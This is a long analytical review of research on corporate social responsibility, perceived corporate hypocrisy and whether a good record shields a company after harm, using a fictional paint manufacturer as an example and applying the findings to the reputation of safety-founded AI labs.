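Advice to companies tends to skip over this problem. *Proactive vs. Reactive CSR* (2025), a research brief from the Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship for its members, advises companies that want better relationships with customers to focus on proactive activities. Any programme a company launches before it is accused of anything is proactive, but once it has been accused, it can only choose between a late programme and none, at least on that issue.

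Rim and Ferguson's experiment compared launching a programme after a crisis with launching none. They had 371 American consumers read about a fictional pharmaceutical company that had recalled a vaccine after someone tampered with it. Some read that the company could have prevented the tampering, and others read that it was a victim. In some versions the company then announced either a mass vaccination campaign in Africa, which was related to the crisis, or computer training in Africa, which was not. In others it announced no programme. Some participants had first read that the company had a history of good works.

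On average, the company's response did not significantly change its reputation or how altruistic people thought it was. Late programmes neither backfired nor repaired the damage. About 120 people read each of the three responses, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

The exceptions concern companies with no history of good works. If such a company could have prevented the tampering, it had a better reputation after announcing computer training than after announcing nothing. If it was a victim of the tampering, it had a better reputation after announcing computer training than after announcing vaccination. This fits the results for Zenet and Exxon, which also gained most from supporting a cause unrelated to their own harm. But each of the twelve groups had only about 30 people, so a few unusual answers could have moved these results. People also rated the link between the vaccination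 campaign and the vaccine recall at only 4.25 out of 7, compared with 2.97 for the computer training, so even the cause chosen as related was only moderately so. The computer training improved the company's reputation without making people think it more altruistic, so a late programme can apparently help a company even if it doesn't change what people think of its motives.

### What happened to sales

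All these experiments measure what people say they think, but *The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Brand Sales* (Nickerson, Lowe and colleagues, 2021) uses sales data. It covers 80 announcements of CSR programmes made between 2002 and 2011 by the owners of 55 consumer brands, in 21 product categories such as cereal and facial tissue. For each announcement, the study compares the brand's weekly sales in the year before and the year after with the sales of competing brands that announced no programme in that period. It controls for other influences on sales, including prices, advertising, shop displays and news coverage of the brand's owner.

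They sorted the programmes by whether and how they dealt with harm the brand causes. A corrective programme changes the product or the way the company makes it, as when a bottled-water brand uses less plastic. A compensating programme leaves the business as it is but makes up for some of the harm, as when the same brand pays for plastic recycling. A goodwill programme supports an unrelated cause, such as literacy. Hadley's and Corran's water tests would both be compensating. Refitting a factory so it can't leak solvent would be corrective, and sponsoring a football stadium would be goodwill.

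Nickerson and colleagues also ran three experiments with 507 people in total. Participants read about a brand of cereal, coffee or bottled water and said on a seven-point scale how likely they were to buy from it. They then read about one of the brand's programmes and answered the same question again. The table compares the experiments with the sales data. The long-term change in sales is larger than the short-term one because part of any gain or loss carries over into later weeks.

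| Type of programme | Announcements | Short-term change in sales | Long-term change in sales | Change in likelihood of buying (experiments) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective | 27 | +1.0% | +1.5% | +0.87 points |
| Compensating | 19 | +3.05% | +4.6% | +0.58 points |
| Goodwill | 34 | −3.45% | −5.2% | +0.28 points |

In shops, brands' sales rose when they addressed harm they had caused and fell when they gave to unrelated causes. Nickerson and colleagues attribute this to accountability. They argue that people forgive someone who admits a fault and makes amends, and treat brands in much the same way. In the experiments, participants judged corrective programmes the most sincere and goodwill programmes the least, and this partly explained differences in how likely they were to buy.

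The experiments and the sales data only partly match. Nickerson and colleagues reasoned that people would like corrective programmes best, because changing the business shows the most accountability. Participants in the experiments did, but compensating programmes raised sales three times as much as corrective ones. That average comes from only 19 compensating announcements, so a few successful brands could strongly affect it. Goodwill programmes lowered sales but slightly raised people's stated likelihood of buying, which the researchers attribute to the artificial setting of the experiments.

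The gains from compensating programmes are also hard to reconcile with the result for Yoon and colleagues' cigarette manufacturer. Its advertised support for cancer charities, which would count as compensating, lowered students' opinion of it. The source of the information may explain part of the conflict. About 95% of the announcements in the sales data also received prominent newspaper coverage on the day of the press release, and support for a close cause did not clearly harm Zenet or Exxon when a neutral source reported it. A cereal brand also has less to make up for than a cigarette manufacturer.

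These results show that corrective programmes can raise sales, but Nickerson and colleagues didn't sort the announcements by whether anyone had accused the brand beforehand. If a bottled-water company cuts its use of plastic before anyone accuses it, its programme is both corrective and proactive, so the sales data can't show whether programmes launched after a scandal work. Sales also don't measure belief in a company's motives. The researchers suggest, for example, that goodwill programmes may reduce sales because they use up money that could have been spent on customers and retailers. The researchers tried to correct statistically for the fact that companies chose their own programmes, but a brand that was already improving its products for other reasons could still appear to have gained from its programme.

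Experiments by Nickerson and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might believe an AI lab's safety claim. A lab that changes its models to make them less dangerous is correcting a harm of its own business, and people may find that sincere whether or not the founders had safety in mind. The second reason is reputation, which had a larger effect in the experiments. Participants considered brands described as socially responsible about 0.86 standard deviations more sincere than brands described as irresponsible, whatever kind of programme they announced. But when brands announced a corrective or compensating programme, participants' likelihood of buying rose less for the responsible brands than for the irresponsible ones. Nickerson and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that such a programme only confirms what people already believe about a responsible brand.

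## When an earlier promise makes a later failure look worse

In the experiments described so far, the story ended after a company did something good. Real companies keep operating, and some later do what they spoke against. People may then accuse them of corporate hypocrisy, which is the main way acting early can work against a company.

### Speaking before or after the misconduct

Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) ran three studies of companies whose conduct contradicted their stated standards of social responsibility. The first compared a company that stated its standards and then broke them (a "proactive" communication strategy) with one that stated them only after the conflicting conduct (a "reactive" strategy). People found the proactive company more hypocritical. The more hypocritical they thought a company was, the less they believed it was socially responsible and the less they liked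 it. The reactive company also looked hypocritical, and the researchers concluded that a statement about social responsibility can do more harm than good.

Both companies in this study misbehaved, so it can't show whether people prefer early programmes to late ones, although Groza and colleagues cited it as if it could. *From Inconsistency to Hypocrisy* (Effron, O'Connor and colleagues, 2018), a review of research on saying one thing and doing another, describes the study correctly.

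When the harm was equal, people judged a company more harshly if it had made its promise before the misconduct rather than after. Part of this difference may come from the definition of hypocrisy. Researchers who later adapted this study's hypocrisy scale asked people whether a company "keeps its promises" and "puts its words into action". A company that makes its promise after the misconduct hasn't yet had a chance to break it. The effect on people's general opinion of the company is therefore more informative than the hypocrisy ratings alone.

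The second study varied how abstractly the company worded its policy. The wording could reduce the risk of speaking first, and it could also make a late statement more effective. A general policy is harder to break. If Hadley has promised to respect the environment, its defenders can argue that one leaking tank doesn't break the promise, but they can't if it has promised that no solvent will ever leave the site. But Effron and colleagues suggest that people who interpret someone's words abstractly find more behaviour that contradicts those words. A critic could say that Hadley's noisy lorries contradict a promise to respect the environment, but not a promise about solvent.

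In the third study, the researchers tested inoculation, in which a company prepares its audience for bad news or criticism before they hear it in full. Hadley might announce its water programme and add that some of its old tanks could still leak. Inoculation reduced perceived hypocrisy and the damage it caused, whether the company spoke before or after its misconduct.

### Credit that the speaker hasn't earned

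In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) argue that people dislike hypocrites for sending a false signal rather than for being inconsistent. Someone who condemns cheating implies that he doesn't cheat, and listeners think better of him for it. If they then learn that he cheats, they feel duped.

The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes the experiments. In the first, 619 people read about possible wrongs such as an athlete using banned drugs and a student cheating on a chemistry exam. They thought better of a character who condemned the wrong, but only if they didn't know how that character behaved. In the second, condemning a wrong did more for a character's reputation than saying outright that he or she didn't commit it. In the third, participants thought worse of a hypocrite who illegally downloaded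 music after condemning the practice than of a liar who did so after denying it.

The fourth experiment separated inconsistency from deception by introducing "honest hypocrites", who condemned something but admitted that they sometimes did it themselves. Their words and deeds conflicted as much as any other hypocrite's, yet participants thought no worse of them than of people who did the same thing and kept quiet. Participants were not as forgiving in the fifth experiment, where hypocrites admitted to a different, equally serious wrong. An admission helped only when it corrected the specific false impression the speaker had given.

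These experiments concern individuals and everyday wrongs, and most companies praise themselves instead of condemning others. A company whose founders broke away from an older one may do both. Suppose the two chemists who started Hadley say they left a large manufacturer because it was careless with solvents. If the results carry over to companies, accusing their old employer would earn them more credit than only describing Hadley's safeguards, but they would also be judged more harshly if Hadley turned out to be careless.

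Effron and colleagues extend the idea of false signalling by defining hypocrisy, as ordinary people understand it, as claiming an undeserved moral benefit, such as looking or feeling virtuous, being trusted, or having the right to judge others. In their account, observers see hypocrisy when they notice that someone's words and deeds don't match and explain the mismatch as a claim to such a benefit. Their example is Ron Shaich, the former chief executive of the restaurant chain Panera Bread, who spoke up for workers' rights and replaced many of his cashiers with computers. Observers would call him a hypocrite if they thought he wanted praise for supporting workers without having to support them himself, but not if they thought he wanted to help workers and couldn't afford so many.

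This helps explain why order matters. In an experiment that Effron and colleagues describe, participants read about a student who promoted safe sex on campus radio and also failed to practise it. They judged the student more hypocritical if the lapse came after the broadcast. If it came before, they tended to infer that the student had learned from it. Readers could infer the same about Corran, but its case is weaker because the newspaper report about the wells gives them another explanation for its change of heart.

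Breaking a promise tends to look hypocritical even to sympathetic observers. When a political leader did one thing and later spoke against it, opponents saw hypocrisy, but members of the leader's own party attributed it to a change of heart. When the leader spoke first and then did the opposite, both groups saw hypocrisy.

Breaking a promise looks worse if the promise was made for moral reasons. Participants in another experiment read about a leader who had opposed gay marriage and later acted to support it. They found him more hypocritical if he had originally appealed to respect for tradition than if he had wanted to avoid the expense of changing government systems, even when they agreed with his new position. Hafenbrädl and Waeger (2021) found that people also judged companies more hypocritical when the companies gave moral reasons for CSR than when they gave business reasons. Students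 in a study by Groza and colleagues most liked the company whose motives they considered values-driven, so the motive people like most at first may also draw the strongest charges of hypocrisy later.

People may even hold leaders to promises that their predecessors made. In unpublished work that Effron and colleagues summarise, participants read about a chief executive who asked the government for debt relief in 2008. They considered him more hypocritical if an earlier chief executive of the same company had petitioned against debt relief for others in 1965. If that result holds up, founders' public principles could count against managers who arrive decades later.

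### Missing a target and working against it

Suppose Hadley promises to halve its solvent emissions within five years. It might cut them by only a fifth and miss the promised result. Or it might meet the target while paying lobbyists to defeat a law on solvents, which suggests that its motives don't match its promise. *When Aspirational Talk Backfires* (Lauriano, Reinecke and Etter, 2022) drew this distinction from a study of employees at a cosmetics company that had won awards for sustainability. Some employees judged the company by its motives and others by its results, so they could disagree about whether the same mismatch between words and actions was hypocritical.

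*Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy* (Wagner, Korschun and Troebs, 2020) draws a related distinction between three facets of perceived hypocrisy. Behavioural hypocrisy is a mismatch between words and deeds, moral hypocrisy involves deception, and a hypocrisy attribution is the conclusion that the company is hypocritical by character. Deceptive practices can lead people to these beliefs, but so can merely inconsistent behaviour. The framework, which is theoretical, suggests that deception should damage a company more than inconsistency.

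A later series of six studies tested whether it does. The first was an exploratory survey, and the other five were randomised experiments. Participants saw what a company said about itself and, in some versions, contradictory information from another source.

| Participants | Company | The company's own account | The other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 338 American students | Nova (invented) | Better results for communities, carbon and human rights | Worse results in the same areas |
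| 300 Americans | Caterpillar | A mission to support communities and protect the planet | Heavy political spending, mainly to block climate action |
| 185 Americans | Nova | Better or worse results | A list of the most or least responsible companies, or nothing |
| 107 adults, mostly British | Nova | Better results | Worse results in the same areas, or nothing |
| 156 British adults | Antrapod (invented) | Environmental goals | Political spending against climate action, or nothing |
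| 450 adults, mostly British | Clorox or Monsanto | Better results (fictitious) | No progress on its goals, lobbying against carbon laws, or nothing |

In all five experiments, people who saw a contradiction found the company more hypocritical. Those who read an edited news article about Caterpillar's political spending rated its hypocrisy 5.27 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.03 among those who didn't. Their odds of writing a reply to the company's tweet were also about 22 times higher. In the later experiments, people who perceived more hypocrisy also felt angrier and were less interested in buying from the company, investing in it or working for it.

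Only the last experiment directly compared a failure to deliver with evidence of a contrary motive. Participants read that a magazine had named the company one of America's most irresponsible, either because it had made no progress on its publicised goals or because it had spent over $3 million lobbying against carbon regulation. Perceived hypocrisy did not differ significantly between the two versions. The researchers concluded that people penalise a company for falling short even when its motives seem sincere.

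The experiments don't fully support that conclusion. Participants who read that a company had made no progress had already seen the company's own graphs showing improvement, so the report suggested that the graphs were false. None of the experiments included an honest failure, in which a company sets a goal, misses it and admits as much. The results show that people object to a company that appears to have misreported its progress about as much as to one that lobbies against its stated cause. Both companies look deceptive, so the experiments leave open whether people judge inconsistency without deception less harshly.

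In most of the experiments, the group that saw no contradiction also saw no bad news, so some of the reaction may have been to the bad news itself. The third study is the exception, because it included companies that reported their own poor results and companies that an outside source praised more than they praised themselves. Contradiction still raised perceived hypocrisy in that study, but only by 0.53 points (from 3.81 to 4.34), compared with a difference of 2.24 points for Caterpillar.

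### Companies people trusted

The last experiment also tested whether a good reputation protects a company. In a poll of the reputations of 100 companies, Clorox, a maker of bleach, had ranked first, and Monsanto, an agricultural chemicals company, had ranked 98th. Participants read that Clorox's rating was excellent or that Monsanto's was very poor. The researchers expected a good reputation to soften the effect of the contradiction, but it made the effect stronger. The report of no progress raised perceived hypocrisy by 1.3 points for Clorox and 0.62 for Monsanto, and the report of lobbying raised it by 1.27 and 0.52.

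People thought worse of Monsanto to begin with, so Clorox's larger fall doesn't mean that it ended up with the worse reputation. A trusted company can also fall further without provoking any special anger. Suppose one observer is 80% sure that a company is sincere and another is 20% sure, and that an insincere company is four times as likely as a sincere one to be the subject of such a report. By Bayes' rule, the first observer falls to 50%, a loss of 30 percentage points, and the second falls to 6%, a loss of 14. The first loses about twice as much confidence but is still far more confident than the second. The experiment can't show whether people punished Clorox for betraying them or simply had more belief to lose. It also compared only two companies, which differ in many ways besides reputation.

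In a field experiment, *When Good Brands Do Bad*, Jennifer Aaker, Susan Fournier and Adam Brasel (2004) followed people's relationships with brands over time. Some people dealt with a brand that had a sincere personality, and others with an exciting one. While nothing went wrong, attachment to the sincere brand grew and interest in the exciting one faded. After the brand let its customers down, relationships with the sincere brand suffered, while those with the exciting brand showed some signs of revival. This looks more like a penalty for betrayal, but the sincerity was in the brand's style, not in a record of good works or a specific promise.

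Investors seem to react more strongly when a company fails on the same subject as its earlier promises. Effron and colleagues cite a study by Janney and Gove (2011) of companies that had backdated stock options, a breach of good corporate governance. Share prices fell further at companies with earlier CSR initiatives on governance than at those whose initiatives concerned something else. A lab founded on safety resembles the first group, because its main promise is about safety and its most serious failures would be safety failures. In other circumstances, past good conduct can soften people's judgement, an effect known as moral capital.

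### What employees see

Employees can compare a company's advertisements with their own experience at work. *Scrooge Posing as Mother Teresa* (Scheidler, Edinger-Schons and colleagues, 2018) studies employers that do more for outsiders than for their own staff. It cites Walmart, which spent $1 billion on social programmes in 2013 while critics accused it of paying wages so low that many of its workers needed food stamps. The mismatch is between how a company treats outsiders and how it treats its staff, so it can arise without a broken promise.

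Scheidler and colleagues surveyed 3,410 employees in several industries. Those who thought their employer favoured outsiders were more likely to consider it hypocritical. Employees who saw more hypocrisy tended to be more emotionally exhausted, and the more exhausted ones were more likely to intend to leave. A single survey can't establish which came first, since exhausted employees may judge everything their employer does more harshly. But a second study, using 1,902 observations from company records and other sources, found that actual staff turnover was higher where spending on outsiders outweighed spending on employees.

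High ideals can make employees harder to satisfy. At the cosmetics company that Lauriano and colleagues studied, ambitious CSR goals raised employees' moral expectations of the company. Scheidler and colleagues point out that outsiders treat employees as a credible source on a company's social responsibility. Employees' disappointment can therefore change what the public believes about the company.

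### What a company can do

Effron and colleagues doubt that any organisation can keep its words and deeds perfectly aligned, because managers have to trade values against each other and some obstacles are beyond their control. They advise leaders who make a public commitment to say frankly why it may be hard to keep. Shaich, for instance, could have said that layoffs are sometimes unavoidable. The results for inoculation and honest hypocrites support this advice. Speakers may not think to take it, because they tend to underestimate the risk. In a preliminary study by one of the reviewers, people recorded a video promoting a value and then described a time they had failed to live up to it. They underestimated how much the mismatch would lower other people's opinion of their character.

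A company can also publish its own bad results. The exploratory survey about Nova asked students to compare a situation where the company reported progress and a news organisation reported decline with one where both reported decline. On average, students preferred the second, with a mean score of 5.01 on a scale where 4 meant no preference. Many explained that the company was being honest, or at least wasn't lying. Those who preferred the first often said that some sign of improvement was better than none.

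Candour doesn't always help. In Forehand and Grier's experiment, students who hadn't suspected a profit motive thought less of companies that admitted one. In *On being honest about dishonesty*, Huppert, Herzog and colleagues (2023) studied people who take nuanced positions on moral questions. They write in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that people penalise hypocrisy socially, but penalise admitting to moral nuance more. This may differ from the result for honest hypocrites because they held firmly to a principle and confessed to breaking it, while someone who takes a nuanced position makes the principle itself conditional. By that logic, Hadley would do better to say that it believes in clean water and has sometimes failed than to say that clean water matters except when it costs too much.

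A company can also avoid breaking a promise by staying silent. Carlos and Lewis found that companies sometimes conceal an environmental certificate they have earned when their other conduct harms the environment, because publicising it would invite a charge of hypocrisy. A company that does this gives up credit for work it has done. If the harm comes out, it also gains nothing over a candid company, judging by the experiment in which people thought no worse of honest hypocrites than of those who kept quiet. A company founded for a social purpose can hardly stay silent, because its founders have already told the public why it exists.

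## Whether a good record protects a company when something goes wrong

One of Hadley's tanks bursts and spills solvent into the river. Nobody outside the company knows whether a weld failed without warning or a manager ignored an inspector. Hadley has paid for its neighbours' water tests for thirty years, so some of them guess that a weld failed, although they would have suspected the manager if the tank had been Corran's. They are giving Hadley the benefit of the doubt in the strict sense. The experiments on hypocrisy suggest that Hadley's past statements could count against it, but its past deeds might help it because they have earned goodwill, or moral capital.

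### Goodwill as insurance

Godfrey (2005), in *The Relationship between Corporate Philanthropy and Shareholder Wealth*, argues that managers who want to make money for shareholders have a reason to give some of it away, because "good deeds earn chits", or favours that the company can call in later.

The good deeds have to be voluntary. A company that obeys the law and meets its obligations seems responsible, but one that does more than anyone expects may seem exemplary. Godfrey therefore bases his theory on philanthropy, which he defines as giving without an explicit exchange. Paying for a school building counts, but a donation that buys the naming rights to a sports arena doesn't. If people think the giving is at least partly altruistic, the company accumulates moral capital.

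The goodwill a company has earned helps it when it causes harm, because people ask whether it meant to do the harm, knew of the danger or was merely careless. Criminal law grades fault in a similar way, which is why a driver who runs someone over on purpose gets a longer sentence than one who skids on ice. People who already think well of a company's character are more likely to see the harm as an accident and to want a milder punishment. The company also keeps more of its customers' trust and its employees' commitment, and its shareholders lose less.

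Godfrey compares this protection to insurance, with the cost of the good works as the premium and the loss that the company avoids as the payout. No ordinary policy would cover such a loss, because insurers want large numbers of similar risks and losses that are accidental and easy to measure. The comparison also suggests that moral capital shouldn't help a company much if everyone can see that it did the harm deliberately, just as fire insurance doesn't pay for arson by the owner.

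Godfrey also assumes that the public consists of many communities with different moral values, so a company can have plenty of goodwill with one group and none with another. If the theory applies to AI labs, years of safety work might protect a lab among people who worry about AI but not among people who think the worry is exaggerated.

### Share prices after bad news

Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2009), in *The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value*, tested the theory with an event study, which measures how share prices react to news. Researchers estimate how a company's shares would have moved without the news and subtract that from the actual movement to get the abnormal return. Suppose Hadley's shares usually move with the market. If the market falls 1% on the day a newspaper reports Hadley's spill and Hadley's shares fall 4%, the abnormal return is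 −3%. If companies with good records lose less than others on similar news, the records may be working like insurance.

The study covered 178 legal or regulatory actions against companies between 1993 and 2003. It distinguished institutional CSR, which benefits society at large or groups that don't trade with the company, from technical CSR, which benefits trading partners. Only institutional CSR protected share prices. Hadley's water tests for its neighbours would be institutional, and a longer guarantee on its paint would be technical.

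Godfrey's theory could explain the difference. A company that treats its customers well can expect them to come back, so treating them well is weak evidence of good character. By the same reasoning, making an AI model more reliable for the businesses that pay for it would give a lab little protection, while publishing safety research that anyone can use might give it more.

Share prices are only indirect evidence of what people believe about motives, because they reflect what investors expect an event to cost. An investor might buy Hadley's shares after the spill because she expects a lenient judge and loyal customers, without thinking any better of its managers.

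### Long records and repeated events

Shiu and Yang (2016), in *Does Engagement in Corporate Social Responsibility Provide Strategic Insurance-Like Effects?*, tested whether protection depends on the length of the record and whether it survives a second bad event. They searched the *Wall Street Journal* for bad news about 399 large American companies from 2000 to 2008, using keywords such as "pollution", "fraud" and "product safety". They removed events that came too close to other important news about the same company, which left 1,384 events.

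They measured CSR with scores from an independent ratings agency, expressing each company's score as a percentage of its industry's average. Short-term engagement was the score for the year of the event. For long-term engagement, they summed half of the score from one year before the event, a quarter of the score from two years before, and an eighth of the score from three years before. A company that scored 160 the year before the event and nothing in the two years before that would get 80, less than the 87.5 for a company that scored the industry average of 100 in all three years.

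Higher long-term scores reduced the loss in share price, but scores for the year of the event did not significantly reduce it. Across the whole sample, the result held for shares but not for bonds. Shiu and Yang had expected a weaker effect on bonds, because bondholders are paid before shareholders and worry less about bad news. The effect on shares was modest, and the models, which also accounted for each company's size and market value, explained less than 4% of the variation in abnormal returns.

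Shiu and Yang also expected the protection to vanish if a company got into trouble again. They took this idea from an experiment by Vanhamme and Grobben (2009), who argued that a company with a long record can dismiss a crisis as a one-time incident. The company can't easily make that claim again after a second crisis. Shiu and Yang call this sudden, rather than gradual, loss of the benefit of the doubt a "credibility cliff". The table shows how strongly the long-term score was associated with a smaller loss, by the number of bad events the company had already had. Larger numbers mean more protection.

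| Bad event | Effect on the abnormal return | Effect on the total abnormal return around the event |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0022 | 0.0077 |
| Second | 0.0009 | 0.0058 |
| Third | 0.0011 | 0.0030 |
| Fourth | 0.0005 | 0.0024 |
| Fifth or later | 0.0007 | 0.0036 |

Only the two estimates for the first event are statistically significant, but that isn't enough to support Shiu and Yang's conclusion that the protection disappears afterward. In the right-hand column, the estimate falls by only a quarter between the first event and the second, which could easily be due to chance. The drop in the middle column is sharper, but it is only about as large as its margin of error. The results are compatible with a sudden loss of protection, a steady decline, or some protection that lasts.

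The rows also cover different companies. The first row includes every company with any bad news, while the last includes only those with a long list of troubles. Investors may give such companies less benefit of the doubt because they are worse companies, whatever their records. Shiu and Yang warn that their results don't establish cause and effect.

### How the public judges a good record

In Vanhamme and Grobben's experiment, a company that answered bad publicity by pointing to its CSR fared better if its history of CSR was long rather than short. The difference depended on how sceptical consumers were. People may suspect that a company adopted a recent programme for the sake of its reputation, but that is harder to believe of a programme that is decades old.

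Chen, Hang and colleagues (2020), in *Corporate Social (Ir)responsibility and Corporate Hypocrisy*, varied a company's record while keeping the harm the same, which avoids the main weakness of the experiments on proactive and reactive programmes. One version of their invented retailer was a leader in reducing youth unemployment in the countryside and had given £2 million every year from 2006 to 2015, whatever its profits. The other gave only 30% of its industry's average and skipped some years when profits were low.

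In the first of the four experiments, 100 Americans read only about the retailer's record. Those who read about the strong record rated its concern about two points more genuine on a seven-point scale. The other three experiments added a harm and a group that read nothing about good works.

In the second experiment, participants did twenty sums as a distraction and then read that a wetland had lost 55% of its birds after the retailer opened a store there. In the third, the retailer closed an unprofitable store and found new jobs for most of its senior staff but did not help its younger workers, and local youth unemployment rose to more than double the national average. The fourth replaced the stories about donations with scorecards that ranked the strong company second out of 56 for its treatment of the environment and the weak one 26th. The harm was either the loss of the birds or the loss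 of a local meeting place.

Participants then rated the company's hypocrisy, where a higher number means more hypocrisy. The averages in the last row are on an 11-point scale, and the rest are on a seven-point scale.

| Participants | Harm | Strong record | Weak record | No record mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 British adults | Birds | 3.76 | 4.50 | 4.13 |
| 325 British adults | Store closure | 3.75 | 4.42 | 4.50 |
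| 576 American adults | Birds or meeting place | 5.57 | 7.49 | 7.65 |

In all three experiments, people judged the company least hypocritical if it had a strong record. The evidence from the first row is weaker, since the 0.37-point difference between a strong record and none isn't statistically significant at the usual threshold. A weak record gave no clear protection in any of the experiments. If this holds for real companies, a few token donations won't help much in a crisis.

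The right-hand column is odd, because a company that has claimed nothing can hardly be a hypocrite. But the hypocrisy scale measures whether people think a company keeps its promises, and people who were just annoyed about the birds may have said it doesn't. It is safer to treat the scores as a general judgement of the company's integrity. Even so, people judged the same harm less harshly when the company had a strong record.

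Chen and colleagues explain the effect through warmth. Psychologists regard warmth, which covers kindness, sincerity and trustworthiness, as one of the two main dimensions on which people judge others, along with competence. A strong record made the retailer seem warmer. People who thought it warm tended to believe that its concern was genuine, and those who believed this saw less hypocrisy. But in the three experiments that involved a harm, ratings of warmth and of genuine concern were so closely related (correlations of 0.76 to 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match) that it's hard to tell whether one produced the other or both measured the same good opinion.

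Competence didn't explain the effect in any of the first three experiments. A good record can persuade people that a company meant no harm, but these results suggest it may not reassure anyone who thinks the company can't control what it makes. An AI lab whose model caused an accident might keep its reputation for good intentions and still lose business.

There are reasons for caution about these results. The researchers dropped about a third of the people they recruited for failing attention checks, so the results describe careful readers, while many people skim the news. Participants also considered the harms only moderately bad. Other researchers have found less protection. Shim and Yang (2016), for example, found that a history of CSR made no difference to perceived hypocrisy.

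### Moral credits and moral credentials

Daniel Effron and Benoît Monin (2010) asked when observers excuse a person's bad behaviour because of earlier good behaviour, which psychologists call moral licensing. They distinguished two ways this could happen. With moral credits, the observer agrees that the person did wrong but thinks the earlier good deeds make up for it. With moral credentials, the good deeds change what the observer thinks happened. Someone who knows about Hadley's thirty years of water tests may conclude that the burst tank was an accident and that there is nothing to forgive. Godfrey's insurance depends mainly on credentials, since it works by changing what people believe about the company's intentions.

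Credentials help only when there is some doubt about what an act meant. If a reporter publishes a memo in which Hadley's managers order workers to pour solvent into the river, a good record can't make the order look like an accident. In Effron and Monin's research, good deeds could excuse ambiguous wrongs, but a blatant wrong on the same or a closely related issue looked hypocritical. Observers were readier to excuse a wrong in a different domain, because it didn't contradict the values the good deeds seemed to show. By this logic, thirty years of water tests might help Hadley if its managers underpaid their cleaners, but would make the memo about the river look worse.

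Chen and colleagues tested whether it matters if a company's record and its failure concern the same issue. In the store-closure experiment, the retailer's record concerned either youth unemployment or protecting birds. A strong record reduced perceived hypocrisy in both cases, but more when it concerned birds, which were unrelated to the harm. The size of the difference is unclear because the manuscript's averages for the weak record in each domain (5.79 and 5.71) don't fit its overall average of 4.42. They match its figures for a different question, which suggests a copying error. In the fourth experiment, the difference between domains was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance. A good record therefore gave a company some protection even when its failure concerned the same issue, a milder result than Effron and Monin found for individuals.

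Bayes' rule shows how much of this a reasonable observer would accept. The numbers in this example are invented. A careful manufacturer has a 1% chance of a burst tank in any year, and a careless one has a 5% chance. A memo like the one about the river would ever be produced by 0.1% of careful manufacturers and 5% of careless ones. The observer is 80% sure that Hadley is careful, because of its record, and 50% sure about a manufacturer she has never heard of. The table gives her confidence that each company is careful.

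| What the observer learns | Hadley | Unknown manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has gone wrong | 80% | 50% |
| One tank has burst | 44% | 17% |
| Two tanks have burst | 14% | 4% |
| No tank has burst, but there is a memo ordering the dumping | 7% | 2% |

After one burst tank, Hadley's record still adds nearly 30 percentage points to the observer's confidence in the company. After two it adds about 10, and after the memo about 5. Enough bad evidence outweighs any good record, so the observer can stop giving Hadley the benefit of the doubt without feeling betrayed. Because her confidence falls gradually, real observers who abandon a company suddenly after its second accident are reacting to more than the evidence about its carelessness.

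On this calculation, people rate Hadley above the unknown manufacturer whatever happens, so the calculation can't explain why a good record would ever count against a company. The research on false signals can, because Hadley's neighbours learn from the memo that the company didn't deserve the credit they gave it.

Bayes' rule also suggests that a record in the same domain as the harm should sometimes help more than one in a different domain. Thirty years of careful water testing are better evidence of how Hadley looks after its tanks than thirty years of support for literacy would be. The results for the retailer seem to conflict with this, but readers had little room to reinterpret its harms, because a university had blamed the store for the loss of the birds and the managers had chosen which staff to help. After an unexplained accident, such as a burst tank, the record has more room to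 change what people think happened.

Moral capital may make managers careless, as insurance can. Ormiston and Wong (2013) used moral licensing to explain why chief executives whose companies have done good may be more willing to risk irresponsible conduct. Shiu and Yang suggest that protected companies could pursue riskier strategies, but their suggestion excludes morally riskier ones. Observers who suspect that a good record makes managers careless have a reason to trust it less.

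### When a record protects a company

These results conflict with the research on hypocrisy partly because the studies measured different things. The experiment with Clorox and Monsanto measured how much opinion changed, and the trusted company lost more. Chen and colleagues compared opinions after the harm, and people thought better of the company with the stronger record. A company can lose more than a less trusted one and still be better regarded afterward, as Hadley was after the first burst tank.

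The studies also differ in whether the company had made promises or done good. Wagner, Lutz and Weitz studied companies that stated a standard and broke it, while the retailer had given money and time. Closing a store doesn't undo ten years of donations, but dumping solvent does break a promise not to dump it. Companies with long records have usually made promises as well, so most real cases involve both.

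The remaining conflict between the findings depends on the kind of harm. Janney and Gove studied the backdating of stock options, which is hard to pass off as an accident and directly contradicts a commitment to good governance. That may be why companies with such a commitment lost more. In the study by Godfrey and colleagues, the institutional CSR that protected companies would often have been unrelated to the lawsuit or fine.

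A safety-founded lab does poorly on several of these conditions, because its worst failures would concern safety and its record may be short. Repeated incidents would also use up its goodwill. Its record would protect it most in a first accident with an unclear cause, after several years of safety work that outsiders knew about and that continued when money was short. An older technology company with decades of unrelated philanthropy might be better protected against an AI accident than a safety-founded lab, though none of these studies tested AI companies.

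| Condition | A good record tends to protect when | It tends to help less, or backfire, when | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | the harm could have been an accident | the company plainly did wrong | Effron and Monin, on individuals |
| Domain | the record and the harm concern different issues | they concern the same issue, especially if the wrong is blatant | Chen and colleagues; Janney and Gove |
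| Number of events | it is the first | it is the second or later, though the estimates are uncertain | Shiu and Yang |
| Length and consistency | the company has done good for years, in bad years too | its good works are recent or occasional | Vanhamme and Grobben; Shiu and Yang; Chen and colleagues |
| Who benefits | society at large does | only trading partners do | Godfrey and colleagues |

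## Being founded for a purpose compared with adopting a programme

People may judge a founding purpose differently from a good record, however early the record starts, because the purpose is the reason the company exists. If Hadley stopped paying for water tests, its neighbours would think less of it, but it would still be a paint manufacturer. But if two chemists had founded Hadley to make paint without solvents, and it later used them, customers could fairly ask what the company was for.

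A company's own scandal can't have prompted its founding, which removes the most obvious reason to discount its stated motive. But another company's scandal can prompt a founding. If the chemists left their old employer just after a spill, they may have acted from conscience, or they may have seen that frightened customers would pay for a cleaner paint.

A company's founding purpose is often also what it sells. When an ordinary paint manufacturer pays for water tests, observers can see that it gives something up, because the tests cost money and don't improve the paint. When Hadley's chemists refuse to use solvents, they keep to a principle and also make the product their customers want. Observers learn little about the chemists' motives until the principle costs them sales.

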